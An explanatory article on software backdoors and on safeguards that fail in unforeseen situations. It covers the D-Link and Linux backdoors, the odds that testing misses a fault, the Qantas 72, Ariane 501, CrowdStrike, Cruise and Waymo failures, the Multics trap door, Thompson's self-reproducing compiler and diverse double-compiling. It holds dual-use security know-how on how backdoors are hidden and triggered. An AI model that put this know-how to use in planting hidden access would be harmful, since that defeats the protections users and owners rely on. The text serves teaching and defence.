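# Backdoors and unanticipated failures in systems designed to be safe

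## What is a backdoor, what is an unanticipated failure, and what do they share?

A backdoor is a way past a system's protections that someone deliberately built and hid from the system's users, and often from its owners. An unanticipated failure happens when a system does harm, or fails to prevent it, in a situation its designers never considered. Both occur in systems carefully designed to be safe. Specialists have mostly studied them separately, backdoors in computer security and unanticipated failures in safety engineering. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of computer security in the US military, saw only tentative signs that the two fields were converging. The subjects belong together because testers can try only a small share of the inputs a system might receive, and the untested inputs can include ones that trigger either kind of fault.

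### Terms

A hotel-room safe with a keypad is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | On the hotel safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | A part of a system whose job is to prevent harm or limit it | The electronic lock |
| Specification | The statement of what a system must do, against which people test it or prove it correct | "The door opens only for the current guest's code" |
| Operating profile | How often each kind of input occurs in real use | Guests key in four digits, mostly morning and evening; almost nobody keys in thirty |
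| Edge case | A rare input or combination of conditions at or beyond the limits of what the designers considered | A guest types the code while the battery is dying |
| Latent flaw | An unintended defect that does nothing until particular conditions arise | The code resets to 0000 when the voltage dips |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can use | A thief hears about the reset and drains the battery |
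| Backdoor | A deliberately made way past a system's protections, hidden from its users and often from its owners | A second code, known only to the lock's programmer, opens every safe of that model |
| Trigger | The input or condition that activates a backdoor or a latent flaw | The programmer's code, or the dip in voltage |
| Failure region | The set of all inputs on which a system fails | Every combination of keys and battery level that opens the door to the wrong person |

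The specification has to be written with some care. If the manufacturer required only that the lock open for the stored code and no other, a lock that resets its stored code to 0000 at low voltage would meet the specification, and the thief could still enter 0000 and take the passport.

### The trap doors of 1967

People began to worry about hidden ways into computers with the arrival of time-sharing, which let several people at separate terminals use one machine at once. Earlier computers ran users' programs one after another. On a time-shared machine, strangers' programs and data sat in the same memory, and users worked out of sight of the operators and each other.

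In April 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, chaired a session on the problem at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) warned that an operator could replace the machine's controlling program with a rigged one that had special "ins" for outsiders. A maintenance man might rewire the hardware so that instructions seemed to behave normally while bypassing the protections. A programmer and an engineer working together could bug a machine so well that nobody would notice for a long time, and the bugging "could very easily appear innocent and open". Ware added that some of these leaks needed a deliberate act and others could happen by accident.

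The session's last paper, *System Implications of Information Privacy* (Petersen and Turn, 1967), called such entries "trap doors". It listed threats to shared computers and the countermeasures against each, in a table that Hoffman's *Computers and Privacy* (1969) mostly reprinted. Passwords and other access controls rate "No protection" against entry via trap doors, and restrictions on what programs may do rate "Probably no protection". Encryption makes the files harder for an intruder to read, unless the intruder also gets the keys. Monitoring might raise an alarm or help someone reconstruct the damage later.

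Passwords are rated poorly because a trap door bypasses the check, however strong the check is. Petersen and Turn also recommended systematically verifying the integrity of hardware, software and personnel, which at least addresses the person who might build the trap door. The word "backdoor" later replaced "trap door", partly because cryptographers had given "trapdoor" a different meaning.

### Hidden, disclosed and accidental

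Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* (2018) defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functions or information. It divides a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload that moves the system into a privileged state once the trigger fires, and the privileged state itself.

One of their cases is a router made by D-Link. A browser sends every site it visits a short text identifying itself, and the router's settings page let in any browser whose text was `xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide`. Most of that string, read backwards, is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". The network connection is the source of input, and the matching text is the trigger. The payload is the jump past the password check, and the privileged state is that of a logged-in user.

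Thomas and Francillon distinguish backdoors from related concepts by comparing what a system's developer believes it does, what it actually does, and what its users expect it to do.

- A concealed entry made on purpose exists in the developer's picture and in the actual system. Users do not expect it.
- A disclosed override or maintenance account exists in all three.
- An accidental flaw exists only in the actual system, and neither developer nor user knows of it.

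Disclosed overrides are common. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, mentions in its entry on *back door* that some operating systems come with privileged accounts for field technicians or the vendor's maintenance programmers. Wysopal and Eng write in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007) that manufacturers of network appliances often build in similar access for customer support, which they still count as a risk. Disclosing an override does not make it secure, since a thief who learns the hotel manager's override code can open the safe as easily as one who learns the programmer's secret code. But a hotel that knows about an override can change the code, restrict who has it or buy a different safe.

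Some cases do not fit neatly into one category on the list. According to the *Handbook of Information Security Management*, programmers add trapdoors to help with debugging and usually remove them at the end, but sometimes they forget one or leave it in to make later changes easier. A debugging account that was created deliberately can therefore become a hidden entry through neglect. Zdziarski (2016) writes in *Backdoor* that no technical definition of "backdoor" has ever won wide agreement, and proposes three tests, of intent, consent and access, all of which a mechanism must meet. The tests take disclosure and authorisation into account, so whether a mechanism counts as a backdoor depends on what the owner knew and agreed to as well as what the code does.

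Thomas and Francillon are stricter with manufacturers, who often describe such finds as accidents, leftover debugging tools or a means of updating settings. They examined eleven real backdoors, including the D-Link one, and found that every program contained an explicit path from the trigger to the privileged state. They conclude that the makers cannot claim a mistake and should be held responsible for the result. They seem right that the paths were deliberate, since the D-Link trigger even contains "joel backdoor" spelled backwards. But the existence of a deliberate path doesn't show what its writer meant it for.

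Easter eggs, the jokes that programmers hide in commercial software, are built the same way. Karger and Schell note in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that most Easter eggs respond to a unique key that even extensive testing is unlikely to find, and that programmers added most of them without a manager's permission. According to the paper, the main difference between Easter eggs and malicious software is the developer's intent.

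### Planted flaws that pass for mistakes

A backdoor is harder to classify when its maker disguises it as a mistake. In 2003 someone added a few lines to a copy of the source code of Linux, a widely used open-source operating system. The lines appeared to refuse a certain request if the program making it was running as the administrator, whose user number in Linux is zero. In the language C, two equals signs compare values, while one equals sign assigns a value. The new code used only one, in `current->uid = 0`, so any program that made the request with a particular pair of options had its user number set to zero and gained the administrator's privileges.

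Programmers often make this mistake, and Wysopal and Eng describe the change as a backdoor disguised as a common programming flaw. The maintainers caught it before it reached any user. It was recognizable as an attack partly because the attacker had altered the stored files directly instead of submitting the change in the usual way. If a regular contributor had submitted the same lines normally, a reviewer who spotted the missing sign could easily have corrected it as an ordinary mistake.

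Thomas and Francillon call this kind of entry a deniable backdoor, and argue that nobody can distinguish it from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. Their simplest example is a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, then copies the input in without checking its length. An input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who crafts the input carefully can take control of the program. The missing check looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out deliberately.

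To judge whether a flaw was deliberate, investigators can check version records, which may show who made a change and when, and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Code that only raises a user's privileges and is never reached in normal operation is also suspicious. In one of Thomas and Francillon's constructed examples, the program sends every user to a sound password routine except the user named "bugdoor", whose routine contains a buffer overflow. Few people would believe that was an accident. But Thomas and Francillon concede that all such reasoning relies on human judgement and can't prove intent. A developer who planted a flaw can give the same explanation as one who made a mistake, and the code will be consistent with either case.

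### The chance that testing misses

For a tester, motive matters less than size. A planted entry and an accidental flaw each have a failure region, and the tester finds the fault only by landing in it. Suppose the tester draws inputs at random, and each draw has probability *p* of landing in the failure region. A single test then misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all *n* tests miss is

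(1 − *p*)^*n*

For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. So the result depends on the product *np*, the number of hits the tester should expect.

Take an accidental flaw with *p* equal to one in a million, and run a million tests. The expected number of hits is one, and the chance of missing the flaw altogether is e^(−1), or about 37%. A million clean tests sounds like a lot, and more than a third of the time it would happen with the flaw sitting there. Ten million tests would cut the chance of a miss to about 45 in a million. (How much confidence a run of clean tests justifies when nobody knows *p* is a separate question, for the section on testing.)

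If a backdoor's trigger is a random 64-bit number, only one of 2^64 possible numbers (about 18 billion billion) works, so *p* is about 5.4 × 10^(−20). A billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of finding the trigger. At a billion tests per second, a tester would need roughly 400 years to reach an even chance.

The two faults also behave differently once the system is in use. If the tests followed the operating profile, *p* is also the failure rate in service. People who use a product a million times a day will run into the one-in-a-million flaw about once a day, so it will soon be found even if testers missed it. The backdoor is unlikely to show up this way, since even a billion random inputs a day for a century would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of triggering it.

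The *p* in the formula applies to someone who picks inputs blindly, but the backdoor's maker knows the number and gets in on the first try. A backdoor is therefore an edge case that someone chose so that testing will miss it and its maker can always reach it. When Karger and Schell planted a trap door in the Multics operating system in the 1970s, they made it require a key so that neither accident nor testing would set it off.

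An attacker who discovers an accidental flaw can trigger it at will, just as the maker of a backdoor can, even if ordinary users would encounter it only one time in a million. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how safe a system is when someone may attack it.

Under this model, there also seems to be a tradeoff between making a backdoor look accidental and keeping other people from using it. A secret 64-bit key keeps everyone else out, but anyone who finds the comparison in the code will see that it was deliberate. A planted buffer overflow can pass for carelessness, but its failure region includes many overlong inputs, so a tester may stumble on it and a stranger may exploit it. Thomas and Francillon similarly argue that a trigger based on a bug is simple to build but gives its maker no control over how people will eventually use it.

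### Where the model is too simple

Testers deliberately try inputs such as zero, the largest allowed value, an empty field, or the 29th of February, rather than drawing inputs at random. Accidental flaws tend to occur at such inputs, so a thoughtful tester can find one much sooner than the formula predicts. This skill does not help a tester find a random key, which is no more likely to lie near a boundary than anywhere else.

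The tests are probably not independent either. When one team writes a thousand tests from the same idea of how the system works, they all miss whatever the team overlooked, and the thousandth may add almost nothing. Many systems also keep state between inputs. The hotel safe might fail only after three wrong codes, a power cut and then a correct code, and tests that each start from a freshly reset lock would never trigger that failure.

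People can look for a backdoor by reading a program as well as by running it. A program that recognises a secret key must contain the key or some means of checking for it. A 64-bit key is no harder to find in the code than a four-digit one, because the program checks either with a single comparison. Wysopal and Eng consider most kinds of application backdoor impossible to detect by running the program, because these backdoors depend on secret data or functions that a tester has no way to look for. They recommend inspecting the code for fixed text that the program compares with a user's input, stored data random enough to be a key, and undocumented commands.

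Reading code also has limits as a way to find backdoors. Wysopal and Eng expect automated searches to raise many false alarms that people must sort through, and a determined author can scramble the code or compute the key from other data so that it never appears whole. They add that most security reviews look for vulnerabilities, not backdoors. In their experience, people quickly found backdoors in published source code, but those in programs available only as machine instructions often lasted for years.

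In 1970, the US Defense Science Board's task force on computer security, which Ware chaired, already preferred to check the security of programs by reading them rather than running them. In a passage MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, it wrote that operating systems are too large and complex for anyone to test exhaustively "for every conceivable set of conditions that might arise". The task force wanted designers to divide the controlling program into separate modules and describe each one fully with flowcharts, so that an analyst could check its security on paper.

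## How do safety features fail in situations their designers did not consider?

A safeguard, like any other part of a system, has a specification and conditions under which it fails. It can also act on the rest of the system, for example by pushing an aircraft's nose down, shutting off a guidance unit or moving a car. In a situation its designers did not consider, the safeguard can therefore cause harm itself. Nobody attacked any of the systems described here, and several of the safeguards did exactly what their specifications required.

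### Qantas Flight 72

A wing loses much of its lift, or stalls, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. This angle is called the angle of attack, and the flight computers of the Airbus A330 lower the nose automatically if it gets too high. A false reading could therefore make a healthy aircraft dive. Airbus fitted three separate units to supply the readings, and wrote a filter to catch any unit that went wrong. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the filter worked like this:

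1. Normally the computers used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast that value could change.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle one of the three readings, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, the computers rejected that unit.
4. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers took whatever units 1 and 2 were reporting, averaged it, and used it for one sample without limiting the jump or comparing the three units. Then normal processing resumed.

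Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that a manoeuvring aircraft could rely on an old value, so the computers then had to take a new one. The designers assumed that no fault in a single unit could get past the filter. The filter did stop a single spike, a reading that drifted steadily, and a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, but two short spikes could get past if the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began.

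On 7 October 2008, Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when unit 1 started sending spikes in all its data. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The filter removed almost all of the spikes, but two minutes later a pair got through because of their spacing. The computers averaged the true angle, about 2.3 degrees, with unit 1's reading of 50.6 and used the result, about 26 degrees, as the aircraft's angle. Two protections responded together, one moving the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that tilt the aircraft up or down) by 4 degrees and the other by 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

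The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection, leaving only the 6-degree movement.

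Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an A340, the A330's sister aircraft, temporarily gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second hold. Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment of the new version did not reveal the flaw. The supplier's list of ways the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes happened, but it had seen very few in any one flight. The safety assessment did find one way a false dive could happen, if two units failed at the same moment, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

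The ATSB thinks the designers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through the effects of every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially in the transitions between modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but this algorithm was small and had just changed.

There had been little warning in service. In 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. Flight 72 was the only known case of the filter failing in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of fewer than four per 100 million hours. The certification rules allowed that rate for an accident of this severity, so the filter met its numerical target even though its failure injured more than a hundred people.

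The ATSB never established what caused the spikes. One possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell. A similar suspicion arose after a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people. Airbus said in November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. For most of them, the fix was to reload an earlier version of the software, which suggests that an update had introduced the weakness.

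### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Airbus had at least planned for a unit that kept running and sent wrong data, whereas the designers of the guidance system on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket planned mainly for a unit that broke. The rocket measured its movement and orientation with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. One ran as a standby for the other. If the software in either unit encountered an error it had no instructions for handling, the specification required that unit to report the failure, record it and shut down its processor.

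Shutting down one of two identical units when it detects an error is reasonable if the cause is a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. On Ariane 5's maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the error was in the software, which was the same in both units, so both shut down.

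- A routine that aligned the units before launch kept running after lift-off. It dated from earlier Ariane rockets, where it let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used it for that once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no need of it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same.
- Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A number in the routine that depended on this velocity grew too large for the 16-bit integer the software tried to store it in, which can hold nothing above 32,767.
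- The standby unit shut down about 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began. The active unit shut down about a twentieth of a second later, for the same reason.
- The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
- The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system blew it up, as it was meant to.

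The number that overflowed served no purpose in flight, and the routine would have ended about ten seconds later. If the units had discarded the result and kept sending their measurements, the rocket would probably have survived. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", because a unit cannot recalculate its orientation in mid-flight after a shutdown.

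Engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor within its 80 percent workload limit, and because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The margin existed on Ariane 4, but nobody seems to have checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

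The tests repeated that omission. Engineers tested the units thoroughly for heat, vibration and other conditions, but never with the movements of an Ariane 5 launch. In simulations of the complete flight, they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the loss, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

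The rocket's planned flight fell within the failure region, so a single realistic simulation would have exposed the fault. In the formula for missed faults, *p* was close to one in real use and zero in the tests, so the number of tests made no difference.

### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, tests missed a fault for much the same reason in Falcon, a program that the security company CrowdStrike sells to protect computers from attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules, which an interpreter on each machine reads. Because the rules are data, the company can change them without releasing a new version of the program. A separate tool, the validator, checked each file before release.

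In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect misuse of the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value.

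On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which needed a specific match in that field. The validator passed them. On customers' machines, the interpreter looked for the twenty-first entry in a list of twenty, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were caught in these loops, and Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million.

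The automated tests of the new rule type had consisted of 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the twenty-first and last field. The rule type also passed a stress test, and the first several live releases went well. None of this exercised the faulty path, although each success seemed to add evidence that the feature worked. A single test with any ordinary value in the last field would have found the fault, while more tests with wildcards would have kept missing it, however many were run.

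The validator was supposed to be an independent check, but it compared each rule with the same written definition that CrowdStrike's rule-writing tool was built on. It had no way to detect that the definition itself did not match the program. CrowdStrike also put each version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, but those used the rule files current at the time, before the July file existed.

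CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, made the interpreter check the length of the list before reading from it, and required a test with a specific value for every field. It also began releasing rules in stages, which it had not done with the faulty file.

### The Cruise robotaxi

CrowdStrike's safeguard crashed because of a plain programming mistake, but the engineering firm Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the actions of a driverless taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The taxi was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After a collision, its software could either keep the car where it was or pull it over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The design relied on the car correctly identifying the type of collision.

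A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and sent her into the Cruise robotaxi's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
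| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

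According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent attributed the pullover to three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute as she walked, but lost her about two seconds before impact and detected her only intermittently after that. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

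The evidence has some weaknesses. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and General Motors are both clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran the investigation, and Exponent's part of the report was published with redactions. Koopman criticizes the car more than the firms did, but had to rely on their measurements.

Some staff told the investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through a collision like this, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was surely unlikely, but the designers only needed to foresee that someone might be under the car after a crash, which can happen in many ways. Koopman argues that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to most trouble that other people cause, and that this one should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Instead, it moved after pausing for a twentieth of a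 second. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he writes that waiting for that confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that with the update the car would have stayed still. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging.

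### Waymo's power cut and closed lanes

Asking a person before moving would have protected the woman under the Cruise car, but two years later the same precaution helped block streets in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo, Google's sister company, ran a large fleet of robotaxis there. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm what they see. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that many requests for confirmation had come at once. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

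A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet has 800 cars, and each sends a request once every four hours, for a total of 200 requests an hour. Ten staff who spend a minute on each request can handle 600 an hour. If a power cut raises the rate to two requests an hour for every moving car, the staff receive 1,600 requests an hour at first. Within six minutes, about 90 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait nine minutes. The queue stops growing only when 500 cars are stuck, because the remaining 300 send 600 requests an hour, which the staff can handle.

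Ten staff were plenty as long as the cars ran into trouble separately, but the designers wrongly assumed they always would. Each request was still sensible on its own, so the problem was hard to find by testing one car.

Waymo expanded to 15 US cities in 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described its cars as continually meeting situations they had "no script to handle". One such situation was a closed freeway lane. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

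California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It filed another recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Entering a closed lane is a driving error that no safeguard caused, but the update was a safeguard, and Waymo had eight recent examples to learn from when writing it.

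### Patterns in the failures

These cases can help explain how safeguards fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often safeguards do more harm than good, because investigators write long reports on safeguards that fail and seldom on ones that work. Airbus told the ATSB that its newer, more complex aircraft have a lower accident rate than earlier generations.

In the Qantas, Ariane and CrowdStrike cases, the designers had planned for faults, but not for the kind that occurred. Airbus had three sensor units, Ariane had two guidance units, and CrowdStrike had a validator. A second guidance unit protects well against a broken chip, but not against an error in the software that both units run.

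*Murphy Was an Optimist* (Driscoll, 2010) gives two reasons why designers' lists of possible faults are incomplete. The first is that designers have little evidence about rare failures. Critical systems often have to keep the chance of failure below one in a billion per hour, and no designer has observed enough hours of operation to know what happens that rarely. Few accounts of rare failures are published, partly because organisations dislike admitting to them. The second reason is that designers think at one level of detail. An engineer working with whole components would never list "a diode turns into a capacitor" as a possible fault, but someone who thinks about the material inside the diode knows that it can crack and that a crack can turn the diode into a capacitor.

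Designers can also choose a "safe" action that is unsafe in the situation that arises. Lowering the nose is right for an aircraft about to stall but dangerous for one in level flight. Pulling over is appropriate for a car with minor damage, but the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. Replacing an action with its opposite doesn't solve this, because the opposite is also wrong in some situations. The Waymo cars waiting at dark intersections, for example, should have moved. After the Ariane explosion, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. But on Flight 72, a sensor unit kept sending data marked as valid when it would have been safer for it to stop.

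These systems had no reliable way to tell which situation they were in. Ariane's guidance units could not distinguish a broken chip from a harmless overflow, and the Cruise car mistook a person underneath it for a side impact. A designer who adds a fallback therefore also has to consider what information will trigger it, and whether the event that makes the fallback necessary could also corrupt that information. This happened in the Cruise accident, where the woman was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly.

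Finally, a safeguard can be overloaded when many units need it at once. The Waymo power cut is the only clear example here, though the CrowdStrike outage had a similar aftermath, when customers had to wait while technicians repaired large numbers of machines by hand. An operator can add staff, or cut demand before the trouble starts. As a storm approached the San Francisco area in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Cutting demand early also requires advance warning, and power cuts usually aren't forecast.

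## How have hidden entry points in software gone unnoticed for years?

Someone who builds a backdoor knows where it is and works to keep others from finding it, whereas the engineers behind Flight 72's filter and Ariane's guidance units would have fixed their mistakes if they had known about them. Over the past fifty years, people have hidden backdoors in machine code, the tools that produce it, ordinary source code, a single constant and test files. A check that would expose a backdoor in one of these places can miss one in another.

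### The Multics trap door

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A compiler then translates it into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. Hardly anyone reads machine code, so someone who alters it after the translation can go unnoticed, because the source code stays the same.

In the early 1970s, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tested the security of Multics, a time-sharing operating system whose designers had made security a goal from the beginning. The Air Force wanted to know whether Pentagon staff with different security clearances could safely share one Multics machine. Karger and Schell used existing flaws to break into the MIT machine where developers worked on the system, then planted a trap door so that they could return even if someone repaired those flaws.

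A trap door hidden in the machine code of a minor routine let any program that called the routine with the right 72-bit key read or change any word in the most protected part of the system. Its creators had first altered a different routine, but developers were about to recompile that one, which would have erased the change. They also reset the date on each file they changed, because staff regularly checked those dates for unauthorised changes. Honeywell, the manufacturer, removed the trap door after learning of their work in 1973.

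Karger and Schell planted another trap door in the software for the next Multics machine to find out whether a manufacturer would ship one to its customers. They made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have armed it. Honeywell delivered the software to the Pentagon, and Karger and Schell checked that the trap door was there. They hinted at it in their report of June 1974, but nobody found it for roughly another year. Then, during an intensive security audit of General Motors' Multics machine, the altered routine returned an error that it should not have. The auditors might have found nothing if the trap door had worked perfectly.

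A customer can remove this kind of trap door by recompiling the whole system from source code, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for that purpose. But Karger and Schell's report had already described how an attacker could get around this by putting the trap door in the compiler, which would then add it to the operating system during each recompilation.

### Thompson's compiler

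Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, read about this idea and built it. He explained the method in three steps in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

1. **Write a program that prints its own source code.** The program can't just contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on forever. Instead it stores its text once, with a gap where the stored text belongs. It prints the text and fills the gap with the same text. Any other instructions in the program get copied along with the rest.
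2. **Give a compiler knowledge that its source code doesn't contain.** The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's example was a character called the vertical tab, which C programmers write as `\v` and computers store as the number 11. A programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source code and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` simply as `\v`, because the existing compiler already turns that into 11. The number passes from each compiler to the next, although it no longer appears in the source.
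3. **Use both tricks to preserve a backdoor.** Thompson added two instructions to the compiler. When it compiled the login program, it would add code that accepted a secret password. When it compiled a compiler, it would add both instructions again. He compiled this version, installed it, and put the clean source code back.

Anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find no sign of the backdoor. Recompiling both from clean source would not remove it, because the only available compiler would put it back.

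*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes how the programmer Russ Cox got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix machine. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The normal compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918, about 20 percent larger. When Cox used the altered compiler to compile the compiler's clean source, the result was also 12,918 bytes. He then recompiled the login program from clean source and logged in as the administrator with the password `codenih`.

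In about 1975, Thompson tried the altered compiler on colleagues by arranging for another Unix group to copy it. They noticed that their compiler got bigger each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that this was a bug, which added an extra zero byte to the stored text in each round. Without the bug, the compiler would have grown once, by about 2,200 bytes, and then stayed the same size. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler, but according to Thompson they never worked out what had been wrong.

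Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that someone could hide a backdoor the same way in any program that handles other programs, and that such backdoors become harder to detect the closer the program is to the hardware.

### Checking one compiler with another

Programmers can now defend against this attack with diverse double-compiling. Cox names David A. Wheeler's PhD thesis as the definitive work on the technique. A tester starts with a suspect compiler A, A's source code, and an unrelated compiler B that can compile the same language.

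1. The tester compiles A's source code with B. The result is a new compiler, C.
2. A and C contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But if A is clean, they should behave identically, since both come from the same source.
3. The tester compiles A's source code twice more, once with A and once with C.
4. If A and C really do behave identically, the two results will match bit for bit.

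If A were Thompson's altered compiler, it would insert the backdoor in step 3 and produce 12,918 bytes. C came from clean source and never passed through A, so it would produce the normal 10,724 bytes, and the tester would see the mismatch.

The method assumes that A and B do not contain the same backdoor. The tester doesn't need to know which of them is clean, but if both insert the same code, the results will match anyway. A shared backdoor is much less likely if unconnected people wrote the two compilers. B only has to compile A's source once, so it can be very slow, and it can also be small, which makes it easier to check.

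A match shows that the compiler's machine code corresponds to its source code, but not that the source is harmless. If someone had written a backdoor openly in A's source, C would contain it too, and the test would pass.

The comparison also requires reproducible builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce identical machine code. Many compilers don't do this by default, because they include details such as the time, the folder or the user's name in their output. In Cox's experiment, two versions of the altered compiler initially differed in six bytes because one source file was called `ccevil.c` and the other `cc.c`.

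With reproducible builds, anyone can recompile a program and compare the result with the copy its maker distributes. This would expose a change to the machine code like the one Karger and Schell made. It would not expose Thompson's backdoor if everyone used the same altered compiler, because every recompiled copy would contain the same backdoor. Someone also has to run the check, and Cox writes that almost nobody compares distributed programs with their source code, even when the source is public.

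### The InterBase account

Recompiling a program does not remove a backdoor that the manufacturer wrote into the source code. The software company Borland put one in InterBase, a database program. *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (Schneier, 2001) reports that InterBase had no access controls before 1994. When Borland's engineers added them, they stored the usernames and passwords in an InterBase database. The program then had to open this database to check a user's password, but it could not open any database until it had checked the user.

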